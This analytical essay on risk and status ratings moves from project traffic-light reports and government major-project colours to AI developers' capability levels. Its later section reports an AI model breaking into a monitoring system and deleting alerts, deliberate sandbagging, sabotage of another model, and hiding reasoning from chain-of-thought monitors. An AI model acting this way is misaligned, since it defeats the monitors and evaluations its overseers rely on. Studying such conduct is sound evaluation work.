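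*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) comes closer to testing readers. It compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a full report, in a study of 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. On average, all three groups finished their tasks faster and did them better with the card. Developers gave the card a usability score of 67, against 59 for the report. This is good evidence for short summaries, although some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The study does not isolate the effect of a grid or a color.

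A participant in the *RiskRAG* (2025) study, which tested another way of reporting AI risks, liked a heat-map format because it made the main risks easier to spot. AICPA & CIMA claim the same advantage. But the participant was expressing a preference, and the flood experiments show that people can prefer labels that lead them to more wrong answers.

A large test with managers would be feasible. For *What is risk to managers?*, Christoffersen, Holzmeister and Plenborg (2023) recruited 4,287 managers of small and medium-sized Danish companies for an online experiment on how they perceive risk. A similar sample could choose between measures such as those for A and D, with half seeing a colored matrix and half seeing the same matrix in gray.

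## Traffic-light status reports and what happens as they move upward

The people in the flood and wildfire experiments read ratings that researchers had fixed in advance. In an organization's traffic-light reports, the person who chooses the rating often has a stake in the result. These reports give each project or work item a status color: green if it is on track, amber if it has problems that need attention, and red if it is in serious trouble. The color describes how well somebody's work is going, whereas a matrix rating describes something that might go wrong. Senior managers may use the color to judge the person who chose it.

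### Colors by rule and by judgment

Managers can set a status color by applying a fixed rule or by using their own judgment. The US government does both on its IT Dashboard, a public website about its major information-technology investments. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the two methods. The website rates cost and schedule green if they deviate from the plan by less than 10%, yellow if by 10% to 30%, and red if by more than 30%. For overall risk, each agency's chief information officer (CIO) chooses a rating from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk), which the website shows as red (1 or 2), yellow (3), or green (4 or 5). The White House budget office suggests factors to consider but lets the CIOs decide what counts as high risk.

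A rule for assigning colors leaves less room for wishful thinking, but its result depends on the data. GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2011) found that the cost and schedule colors combined recent and older performance, which could mask current trouble in long projects. One investment at the Department of the Interior had a normal cost rating from December 2010 to March 2011, even though its costs in those months needed attention.

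Suppose a project has a budget of $1 million a month. It spends that amount for 24 months, then $1.4 million a month for the next six. It is 40% over budget for the last six months, which would be red, but only 8% over budget since it began, which would be green. The color can therefore depend on the period measured, even if everyone reports honestly.

Teams can also influence a rule's result by choosing what to count. Microsoft's *There's No Room For Watermelons*, a blog post by an engineering manager, describes a test team that looked green on the share of its tests that ran automatically because it had left out tests that people would always have to run by hand. If 80 of 100 tests are automatic, leaving out the other 20 raises the figure from 80% to 100%. Engineers call this "watermelon" reporting because the status is green on the outside and red on the inside.

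### One red item among ten

A senior manager seldom sees the color of every work item. Somebody combines the colors into one for the project, using a roll-up rule. Suppose a project has ten work items, nine green and one red. Three common-sense rules give these results:

| Roll-up rule | Calculation | Project color |
|---|---|---|
| Worst item | One item is red | Red |
| Majority | Nine of ten items are green | Green |
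| Average (green 1, amber 2, red 3) | (9 × 1 + 1 × 3) ÷ 10 = 1.2 | Green |

Averaging ranks is as unsound here as it is for matrix scores, but the larger problem is that none of the rules depends on what the red item is. Green may be a fair summary if the red item is an optional feature, but it is wrong if the other nine need that item in order to work, because the project is then in serious trouble.

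At a second reporting layer, a director oversees ten such projects with 100 work items in total, and the red item is the only one in trouble. The majority and average rules both rate its project green, so the director receives ten green marks. These average exactly 1.0, the same as if all 100 items were green. Even if the project managers passed up their averages instead of their colors, the red item would raise the director's figure only to 1.02.

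Two layers of summary can hide far more than one red item. Under the majority rule, a project with six green and four red items is green, and a portfolio with six green and four red projects is green. If every item in the four red projects is red, the portfolio is rated green with 64 red items out of 100 (6 × 4 + 4 × 10). A majority vote among all 100 items would have produced red. Under the average rule, if anything below 1.5 counts as green and anything from 1.5 to 2.5 as amber, a green portfolio can contain up to 40 red items.

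The worst-item rule never hides a red item, but it makes red too common to be useful. If each item independently has a 5% chance of being red, a project of ten items is red about 40% of the time, and a portfolio of 100 items is red more than 99% of the time. The director would learn only that at least one item was red, which is true of almost any portfolio that large.

GAO used a compromise for its own risk ratings in the 2016 review. It gave each risk on a project's list a weight of 0, 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on its probability and impact, and averaged the weights. (GAO's list of weights shows 4 for the lowest level, but its worked example uses 0.) An average below 3 was green, 3 up to 9 was yellow, and 9 or more was red. GAO chose steeply rising weights to keep small risks from canceling out large ones. In its example, ten risks with a combined weight of 43 average 4.3, which is yellow.

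This helps, but minor risks can dilute any average. Adding five trivial risks with a weight of 0 to that list lowers the average to 2.9, and the project turns green although all its problems remain. One risk at the highest level among nine at the lowest gives 2.7, which is also green. GAO partly guarded against such results by giving a project a worse color if its cost and schedule data or outside reports showed serious trouble.

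### Why people report green

Roll-up rules lose information even when managers report every color honestly. Managers often don't, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* draws on 14 studies, mostly of software and IT projects, to explain why.

In one of these studies, researchers reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers. The managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the biased reports were more than twice as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic.

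Bias of this size could compound in a long chain of command. Suppose a red item passes through three managers, and each independently has a 40% chance of softening it. The chance that it reaches the top as red is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the study's figure comes from project managers' own reports, and managers may be more or less willing to soften a color someone else chose.

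Employees may withhold bad news because they want to look competent or have seen what happened to colleagues who reported it. One interviewee kept escalating problems until managers ended his or her job. People were also less likely to report a problem when they felt responsible for it or thought there was still time to fix it. Waiting for the second reason is not necessarily dishonest, since a manager who expects to solve a problem by Friday may see no point in rating the project red on Wednesday. But the manager may be wrong, and senior managers can't help with a problem they don't know about.

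In a survey of about 250 members of state government project teams, people who were more willing to take risks or had higher career ambitions were more likely to misreport. Misreporting was also more common where the working climate supported self-interest than where people followed rules or professional codes.

Two obvious remedies for inaccurate status reports, auditing projects and putting a powerful executive in charge, can make the reports less accurate. In a study of state managers who reported to an IT oversight board, some managers responded to auditors' questions by trying to hide the status of their projects. The auditors concluded that the managers were incompetent or deceptive and increased their scrutiny, which made the managers more defensive and led to more misreporting. Project managers who thought the executive in charge could affect their careers were more likely to bias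 their reports optimistically, and they were less willing to report honestly on a project that a senior manager had repeatedly championed.

Honest reports don't help if executives ignore them. In three failed Canadian IT projects, staff warned people who had the power to change course, but to no effect. In an experiment with 60 students, readers gave less weight to bad news from a messenger they thought less credible. A follow-up study found that people without an official role, such as auditor or risk manager, were easier to ignore. Even auditors complained that executives played down their warnings. MIT Sloan Management Review also describes the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the US health-insurance website, in October 2013. Some lawmakers said Congress had heard as late as September that the project was on track. But consultants had warned of many of the problems in March, and some senior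 White House officials had received a briefing in April.

Much of this evidence comes from surveys, interviews and hypothetical cases, so it is better for understanding why people misreport than for measuring how often they do. Misreporting can also overstate risk. Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security told GAO that project teams may exaggerate a risk score to get management's attention.

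### The GAO's check on federal ratings

The best way to test status colors is to compare them with an independent assessment of the same projects. For its 2016 review, GAO selected IT investments that planned to spend at least 80% of their 2015 funding on development, which left 95 investments at 15 agencies. GAO rated each one by applying its weighted averages to the agencies' own risk lists from March 2015, then compared its ratings with the CIOs' ratings for April.

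| CIO's rating | GAO: green | GAO: yellow | GAO: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

GAO agreed with the CIOs on 22 investments, saw more risk in 60 and less in 13. The CIOs rated 61 investments green, while GAO rated 15 green.

The agreement is even weaker than it appears from these counts. If the CIOs and GAO had each given out the same number of each color but assigned them at random, they would have agreed on about 24 investments, two more than they did. GAO rated red 38% of the investments that CIOs had rated green and 33% of those that CIOs had rated red, so the CIOs' colors were almost useless for predicting GAO's.

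GAO points to three faults in how agencies produced their ratings, so dishonest CIOs can't be blamed for every mismatch with GAO's ratings. Agencies did not update 40 of the 95 ratings in April, and only 5 of those 40 matched GAO's, compared with 17 of the other 55. Three agencies needed more than a month to produce a rating, so their colors described an older state of the project. Seven agencies did not consider a project's current risks. Six of these looked at whether the project had good risk-management procedures, such as an up-to-date list of risks, which a project about to fail can also have. Only 2 of those six agencies' 14 ratings matched GAO's.

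Even matching ratings could hide disagreement about the reasons for them. The Department of the Interior rated a wildfire-reporting system yellow because it lacked required documents, including a risk-management plan. GAO also rated it yellow, but for large deviations in cost and schedule.

GAO's ratings could also be wrong. CIOs may have known things that the risk lists left out, and GAO accepts that risk ratings involve a great deal of judgment. The Department of Agriculture rated one investment green although 21 of its 44 risks had high scores, because uncertain funding was a recurring concern that its managers had dealt with before. The managers may have been complacent, or their experience may have been useful. GAO also used cost data and outside reports only to raise its risk ratings. But this changed just nine ratings, so without the changes GAO would still have rated at least 51 investments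 as riskier than the CIOs did.

The size of the gap depends on the method. In a 2013 review of 80 investments, GAO found 53 CIO ratings consistent with the risk, 20 partly consistent and only 7 inconsistent. But slow paperwork alone does not easily explain the direction of the errors in 2016. Outdated ratings are too pessimistic for projects that have improved and too optimistic for those that have got worse, so the errors should run in both directions unless most projects were getting worse.

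Some evidence suggests that incentives also affect ratings. GAO reported in 2012 that the Department of Defense had rated none of its investments red between June 2009 and March 2012, and that its ratings reflected factors such as how likely the White House budget office was to conduct a review. An agency can also avoid a color altogether. The Department of Energy reclassified several supercomputers as facilities instead of IT, which removed them from the website. GAO objected but did not accuse the department of hiding anything.

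An investment's color rating can also determine how soon anyone discovers that the rating is wrong. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed red investments every month, yellow ones every three months and green ones every six months. This schedule uses staff time sensibly if the colors are right, but a mistaken green rating can go unnoticed the longest. GAO made 25 recommendations to 15 agencies, which had fully carried out 14 of them by December 2018, according to GAO's *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations*.

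### Five colors become three in Britain

The British government publishes a color rating each year for most of its largest and most complex projects, such as railways, submarines and computer systems. The rating, called a delivery confidence assessment, is an estimate of how likely a project is to meet its objectives on time and within budget. The scale had five levels until 2021 (green, amber/green, amber, amber/red and red) and now has three.

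| Position at end of March | Projects | Green | Amber | Red | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (five colors) | 184 | 41, including amber/green | 84 | 51, including amber/red | 8 |
| 2022 | 235 | 24 | 170 | 27 | 14 |
| 2025 | 213 | 30 | 135 | 31 | 17 |
| 2026 | 189 | 29 | 109 | 34 | 17 |

In the last year of the old scale, only 7 projects were fully red, according to the Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2020 to 21* (2021). A year later there were 27, the most in ten years. The Authority's *Annual Report on Major Projects 2021 to 22* (2022) attributes the increase mostly to the new scale. A reader who compared only the red counts would have thought the projects had got much worse.

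The same report found that the average project had improved slightly. It gave each project a mark from 1 (green) to 5 (red) and took the mean. If amber counts as 3, a portfolio of only amber projects has the same average as one that is half green and half red, although the second has far more projects in serious trouble.

Nick Smallwood, then head of the authority, explained the change to Parliament's Built Environment Committee in *Infrastructure policy-making and implementation in central government* (2023). He thought five colors let people "sit on the fence" with mixed ratings such as amber/green. Under the new scale, red means that a project will not deliver its stated cost, schedule or benefits, amber means that it may deliver them if it meets certain conditions, and green means that it is on track.

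Fence-sitting continued, and the share of projects rated amber rose from 46% to 72%. The ratings also became less informative. Based on how often each color was used, a rating carried at least 1.68 bits of information in 2021 and about 1.01 bits in 2022. A reader can no longer tell an amber project that is nearly green from one that is nearly red.

Smallwood's stronger argument is that red now leads to action. He told the committee that project teams used to receive a red rating and carry on regardless. A red review now comes with recommendations and a follow-up about 12 weeks later, and a second red brings senior officials together to decide whether to reset or stop the project. In 2021–22, 17 of the 19 projects that had a follow-up improved to amber or green. This may show that the help works, but the follow-up assesses whether the team has carried out the recommendations, so a better color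 does not prove that the project will finish on time.

Making red more consequential also gives people a reason to avoid it. In *Stage Gate Assessments*, a bulletin to its own review teams, the Infrastructure and Projects Authority admitted that some had given too much weight to the preference of the project's senior owner, or had worried that a red rating would harm the project. These reviewers came from outside the project, but their independence had not fully protected them from the pressure. The Authority told them to rely on the evidence available at the time and to explain their reasons in writing, particularly when a project was close to the border between two colors. It also prohibited separate colors for different parts of a project. That makes the rating clearer, but reviewers must combine their judgments of the parts into one color, and a reader who skips the written reasons can't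 see how the parts differed.

### The latest British figures

The National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which replaced the earlier authority in 2025, published the latest ratings in July 2026. It rated 15% of the 189 projects green, 58% amber and 18% red, and exempted the other 9% (NISTA, 2026). The previous year, about 15% of 213 projects were red, according to Cedrec's *Major schemes worth nearly £200 billion at risk of failure* (2025).

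NISTA attributes the higher share of reds mainly to changes in which projects are in the portfolio. Most of the 42 projects that left were green or amber, which raises the share of reds without any project getting worse. But the number of reds also rose, from 31 to 34. Three projects left with a red rating and one went from red to green, so at least seven of the 34 must have joined during the year or turned red. New projects often start with low confidence, so the increase is consistent with NISTA's explanation, but the annual totals aren't enough to confirm it.

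The meaning of red is also less clear than Smallwood intended. BCIS's *Most major infrastructure and construction projects require intervention to stay on track* quotes the official definition, which is that successful delivery appears to be unachievable. In the foreword to NISTA's report, the minister insists that red does not mean failure and is often natural for large, complex programs. Both can be true if a project changes its plans, but a reader could reasonably take the same color as a reason to cancel a project or to support it.

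Many of the ratings come from the people responsible for the projects. Each project's senior owner reports a color every quarter, and NISTA replaces it with its own rating only if it has supported or independently reviewed the project in the past six months. The foreword's description of the report as an "independent assessment" therefore applies to only some of the colors. In Australia, by contrast, 88.3% of the government's digital projects had an independent confidence rating in 2026, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key figures*.

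NISTA has also introduced a tool that uses existing project data to flag projects that may soon turn red. NISTA says the tool has already been helpful, especially for projects NISTA does not actively monitor, but gives no error rates. The tool can't be much better than its data, some of which come from the same departments that report their own colors. In April 2026 the government cut the portfolio to about 80 projects, so the change in totals from this year to next will be a poor measure of performance.

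### Coarse scales and bad incentives

Some of these losses would remain if everybody were honest. An average would still hide one red item among nine green ones, and old data would still cover up a recent overrun. Other losses would remain if the scale were perfectly fine. A manager who is afraid to report red can also be afraid to report that a project is 34% over budget. The two kinds of loss therefore need different remedies:

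| Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A red item disappears in the roll-up | Coarse scale | Report how many items have each color, and list every red one with the reason |
| Old results hide current trouble | Rule for the color | Show the last six months beside the total |
| One amber covers very different projects | Coarse scale | Add the expected delay and overrun, or use more levels |
| A manager reports green to avoid blame | Incentives | Get an independent rating, and ask people at several levels |
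| A team leaves out awkward cases | Incentives | Let someone outside the team define what counts |

The remedy has to match what is wrong with the rating. Adding two more colors would not have made CIOs consider risks they were ignoring. An independent reviewer limited to three colors would still have to call most projects amber. Outdated ratings need to be updated more often, with the date printed beside the color.

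Incentives are harder to fix because the remedies depend on how people expect managers to react. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review recommends building trust between project staff and auditors, and having project managers report to a project office as well as to a powerful sponsor. The Microsoft engineering manager argues that a red status with a recovery plan shows leadership, and has never seen one harm a performance review. Like the lunch that ended in dismissal, this is one person's experience. The manager argues more persuasively that a team that reports everything as green is unfair to honest teams, which look worse by comparison and attract unnecessary scrutiny.

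The roll-up rule also affects incentives. Under the worst-item rule, one red item turns the whole project red, and then the whole portfolio, so everyone above the person who reported it has a reason to ask for amber instead. Listing the red item separately avoids this, because the director can see the problem without every project manager in between accepting a red rating.

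## Capability levels set by AI developers and the findings behind them

AI developers, like the owners of British government projects, rate work in which they have a stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish ratings of the dangers a new model could pose, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI also publishes system cards, which describe a model's test results and safeguards, so readers can compare a rating with the findings behind it. This is seldom possible for a company's risk matrix.

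### How OpenAI arrives at a level

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates only dangers that could cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. AI must have a plausible way to cause the harm, and the ability involved must be testable. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not have been able to cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research).

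For each area, OpenAI works out how harm could happen and sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if its abilities would significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if they could create an unprecedented one. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

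Testers then try to find out how much a malicious user could get from the model by using a version that almost never refuses a request and giving it the best software tools available. Automated tests have an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. For one biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this score is 36.4%, the result of an expert at the 80th percentile. Only 12 experts took the test, so the threshold depends on how two or three people did and isn't accurate to a tenth of a percent.

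OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced ways to exploit software flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It uses one test for each skill, and a model must pass all three to be a candidate for High. This rule can miss capable models. If a model with all three skills had a 90% chance of passing each test, and the errors were independent, it would pass all three only about 73% of the time.

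The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. It uses "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In the framework's first version, from 2023, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations. In the 2025 version, it promises independent testing only if testers are available and it thinks the release warrants testing.

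The resulting level measures one cause of risk, the model's ability, so it is not a risk rating in the sense used for a matrix. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well the safeguards stop them. OpenAI's level has no probability or period attached, and every harm the framework covers would belong in the top severity band of the invented matrix. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging practices in AI often fit poorly with established risk management.

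OpenAI does not always distinguish capability from risk when describing its ratings. The GPT-5.3-Codex card describes the model as "High capability" in cybersecurity and "High risk" in biology, although both ratings come from the same framework.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a fuller scale. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described it as a "matrix approach", but the framework used a scorecard without axes for likelihood and severity. Each row was an area of risk, and the two columns gave its level before and after safeguards.

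| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| What OpenAI rates | Risk before and after safeguards | Capability, with a separate judgment of the safeguards |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower after safeguards | If High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
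| Condition for further development | High or lower after safeguards | If Critical, safeguards during development as well |

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework described its levels as "speculative". Its sample scorecard, which OpenAI made up to show the format, included a row for "unknown unknowns" rated Low. It is hard to see what evidence could justify a low rating for dangers that nobody has identified.

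OpenAI said in 2025 that it had dropped the Low and Medium capability levels because they played no operational part. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepts that every model would be at least Low, that everyone agreed Medium models could go on sale, and that any decent model would by then be at least Medium. But he thinks the lower levels helped people compare models and ask how dangerous a Medium one was. Without them, a model far below the High threshold has the same rating as one just under it.

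The scorecard also lost columns and rows, which cut the most information it could carry from 16 bits (four areas with four levels each, before and after safeguards) to about 4.75 (three areas, each rated below High, High or Critical). The real loss is smaller, because many models would have had the same ratings and the second column depended heavily on the first. But readers no longer get a level for the risk that remains after safeguards, or for persuasion, which OpenAI decided did not meet its criteria for severe harm.

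In return, each remaining level has a consequence, and the system cards include some useful numbers about safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, a model released in July 2025, OpenAI tested an automated monitor that looks for dangerous biological content. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 83.8% of what it should have caught. A specialist can learn more from this figure than from a rating of "Medium after safeguards".

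The same word can also mean different things in the two versions. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI could not release a model that was still rated High after safeguards. The 2025 version lets it release a High model if it judges the safeguards good enough. The ability to help experts create a known biological threat was rated Medium in 2023 but has no level in 2025. OpenAI still takes this danger seriously and built safeguards against it for ChatGPT agent, but the 2025 levels don't show that.

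### "High" in biology without definitive evidence

ChatGPT agent was the first clear case of a precautionary label. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Three months earlier, OpenAI had determined that o3, one of its previous models, was not High in any area. A reader who saw only the two ratings would expect a large difference between the models, but the test results are much closer:

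| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology laboratory problems | No higher than earlier models |
| 108 questions on laboratory protocols | Best score, but below the median expert |
| 25 selected questions from a virology test | Much the same |
| 10 selected questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 |

*ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post by an outside reader of the card, also concludes that the model performed similarly to o3.

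The last result in the table is the best evidence for a real difference, though it comes from only ten questions. If a model had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, as o3 did on average, it would get four or more right about 5% of the time by luck. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that ran this test, found that the agent did better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

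Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the model. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. A careful reader of these findings could place the model on either side of the threshold.

The measurements were uncertain too. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert's 42%. After what the company calls "further decontamination efforts", to keep exposure to the answers from inflating the score, the same model scored below the median expert.

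OpenAI defends the label by arguing that its models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements can eventually carry a model over the threshold. This is reasonable, since any threshold will separate two models that are almost the same, and a developer that waits for a large jump might never act. However, the change of label does not show the reader how small the step was.

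A simple calculation shows why precaution can be right even when the evidence is weak. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion if the model really has the dangerous ability. If *p* is the probability that it does, the safeguards are worth their cost when

*p* × $1 billion > $50 million, or *p* > 5%.

A developer who follows this rule gives the same label to a model with a 6% chance of having the ability as to one that certainly has it. Both need safeguards, but the label combines the size of the danger with the strength of the evidence, as an amber rating on a risk matrix can.

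### "High" in cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High capability in cybersecurity. This was the company's first precautionary label in that area. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, but OpenAI describes passing them as "necessary but not sufficient" for High and concluded only that it could not rule the level out.

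It had good reason for this caution. The definition of High refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but the most realistic test, Cyber Range, uses simulated networks that lack the defenses and monitoring of such targets. Even a perfect score would not settle whether a model meets the definition. The other two tests, which use prepared puzzles and flaws in web applications, resemble a full attack even less.

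OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* calls GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous model in the series, "very capable" in cybersecurity but below the threshold for High. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex performed equally well on the puzzles. On the web application challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of these challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

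This gap may have decided the rating. OpenAI uses the web test to measure consistency, and says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High. If the older model failed that test, the passing mark is above 87% and no higher than 90%.

Cyber Range shows a clearer improvement, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. But OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would pass 97% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence of reliability, which is one of the three skills that High requires.

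A "failed" result can leave out just as much. In a scenario that tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could avoid detection, the model set off too many alarms. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model could not find another way, so the table of results records a failure and omits one of the more worrying findings in the card.

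Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, ran its own challenges on GPT-5.3-Codex and compared it with two older models:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking (below High) | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

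On these figures, a model below High did at least as well as the High model in every category. Irregular did not run all the models with the same software, so the comparison is imperfect. But a reader who knew only the levels would not predict this result. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

### How the caveat gets lost

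OpenAI openly states on the summary pages of both the *ChatGPT agent System Card* and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it lacks definitive evidence. Reading one paragraph of either summary is enough to understand the label correctly.

People who get the news second-hand may not learn that OpenAI applied a level without definitive evidence that the model had reached it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company's blog post kept the caveat. In the earlier case, Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had said the company activated its safeguards without definitive evidence. But Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented the increased risk as a fact in its headline, although its first sentence says only that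 the model "might" raise the risk.

OpenAI's own documents can also omit the caveat that a High rating was a precaution. In August 2025, OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology "similarly to ChatGPT agent". In the biology section of the February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI justified the rating by noting that it had done the same for other GPT-5 models, but did not repeat that the original decision had been a precaution. A reader who started with this card could easily mistake the rating for an established finding.

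OpenAI was more careful with a later model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened security but did not yet designate the model Critical. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, after more tests, it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

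The two labels therefore had different standards of evidence. In February, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In August, it also could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, but it did not apply that label until it had found more evidence. A reader who assumes that Critical is simply the next step above High will miss that OpenAI believed Astra had Critical capabilities, whereas it was unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex had High ones.

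Google DeepMind keeps one of these distinctions by using an early-warning mark separate from its capability thresholds. It can report that a model has triggered the warning without reporting that it has reached the threshold. OpenAI has to put the same information in a sentence next to the label, and readers can leave out a sentence more easily than a mark.

### How much one level covers

High was OpenAI's top cyber rating in practice from February until September 2026. The models that held it included GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI uses as the main comparison for Astra. The two best series of test results for comparing levels are those for Cyber Range, from OpenAI, and CyScenarioBench, from Irregular:

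| Model | Cyber level | Cyber Range scenarios passed | CyScenarioBench success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | 9 of 15 | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | 8 of 15 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | 12 of 15 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | | 59% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the last two figures, an increase from 27% to 59%, and appears to use GPT-5.6 Sol as the starting point. If the benchmark stayed the same between February and September, success rates rose by 27 percentage points while the label stayed at High, nearly half of the total improvement, and by another 32 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

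This is range compression, which can affect decisions. A company that bought access to a High model in February and replaced it with another High model in the summer would have had no reason to review its security if it relied on the rating, even though the first model solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks and the second solved more than a quarter.

In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, but called it "very capable" and expected its models to cross the High threshold soon. That warning was useful, but the rating alone does not distinguish a model close to High from one that can barely program.

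A Critical rating can also mislead readers by suggesting that the model can break into anything. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once in Atomic, one of Irregular's simpler-sounding suites. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws. But it left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the highest category, Elite.

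OpenAI's rewording of the scale also made it easier for a model to be rated Critical. In 2023, one way to qualify was to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 text requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model that fails most of the harder FrontierCyber challenges would have trouble meeting the older condition. Astra might still have been Critical under the 2023 scale because it could meet a second condition, which OpenAI left unchanged, by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. But OpenAI's public explanation of the rating uses the newer wording of the first condition. People who compare Astra's level with the 2023 scale may therefore think OpenAI's finding is stronger than it is.

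### Findings that have no level

Some important findings fall outside the three rated areas. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, measured how well GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage another model when told to do so. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release.

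OpenAI treats sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, as a subject for research and sets no High or Critical thresholds for it. But sandbagging makes the levels in other areas less trustworthy, because a model that does it may get a lower rating than it should. The 2025 framework tells testers to work around sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Readers can't tell from the ratings whether testers had to do either.

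OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it answers, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. OpenAI watches for bad behavior partly by reading this reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The card also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. The two findings are hard to weigh against each other, since a model that is better at hiding its reasoning could receive fewer flags even if it misbehaved just as often. OpenAI gives neither finding a level, which avoids implying that the question is settled.

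Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against people's intentions, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The change shows that Anthropic judged the risk to be higher, but not by how much. It also doesn't show whether the newer model behaved worse in tests or behaved as well but was harder to test.

### Levels as triggers for safeguards

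The developers' best reply to such criticism is that the levels exist to make them act. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High and Critical as "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments". A label that only triggers safeguards needs to convey very little information, and anyone who wants the details can read the system card.

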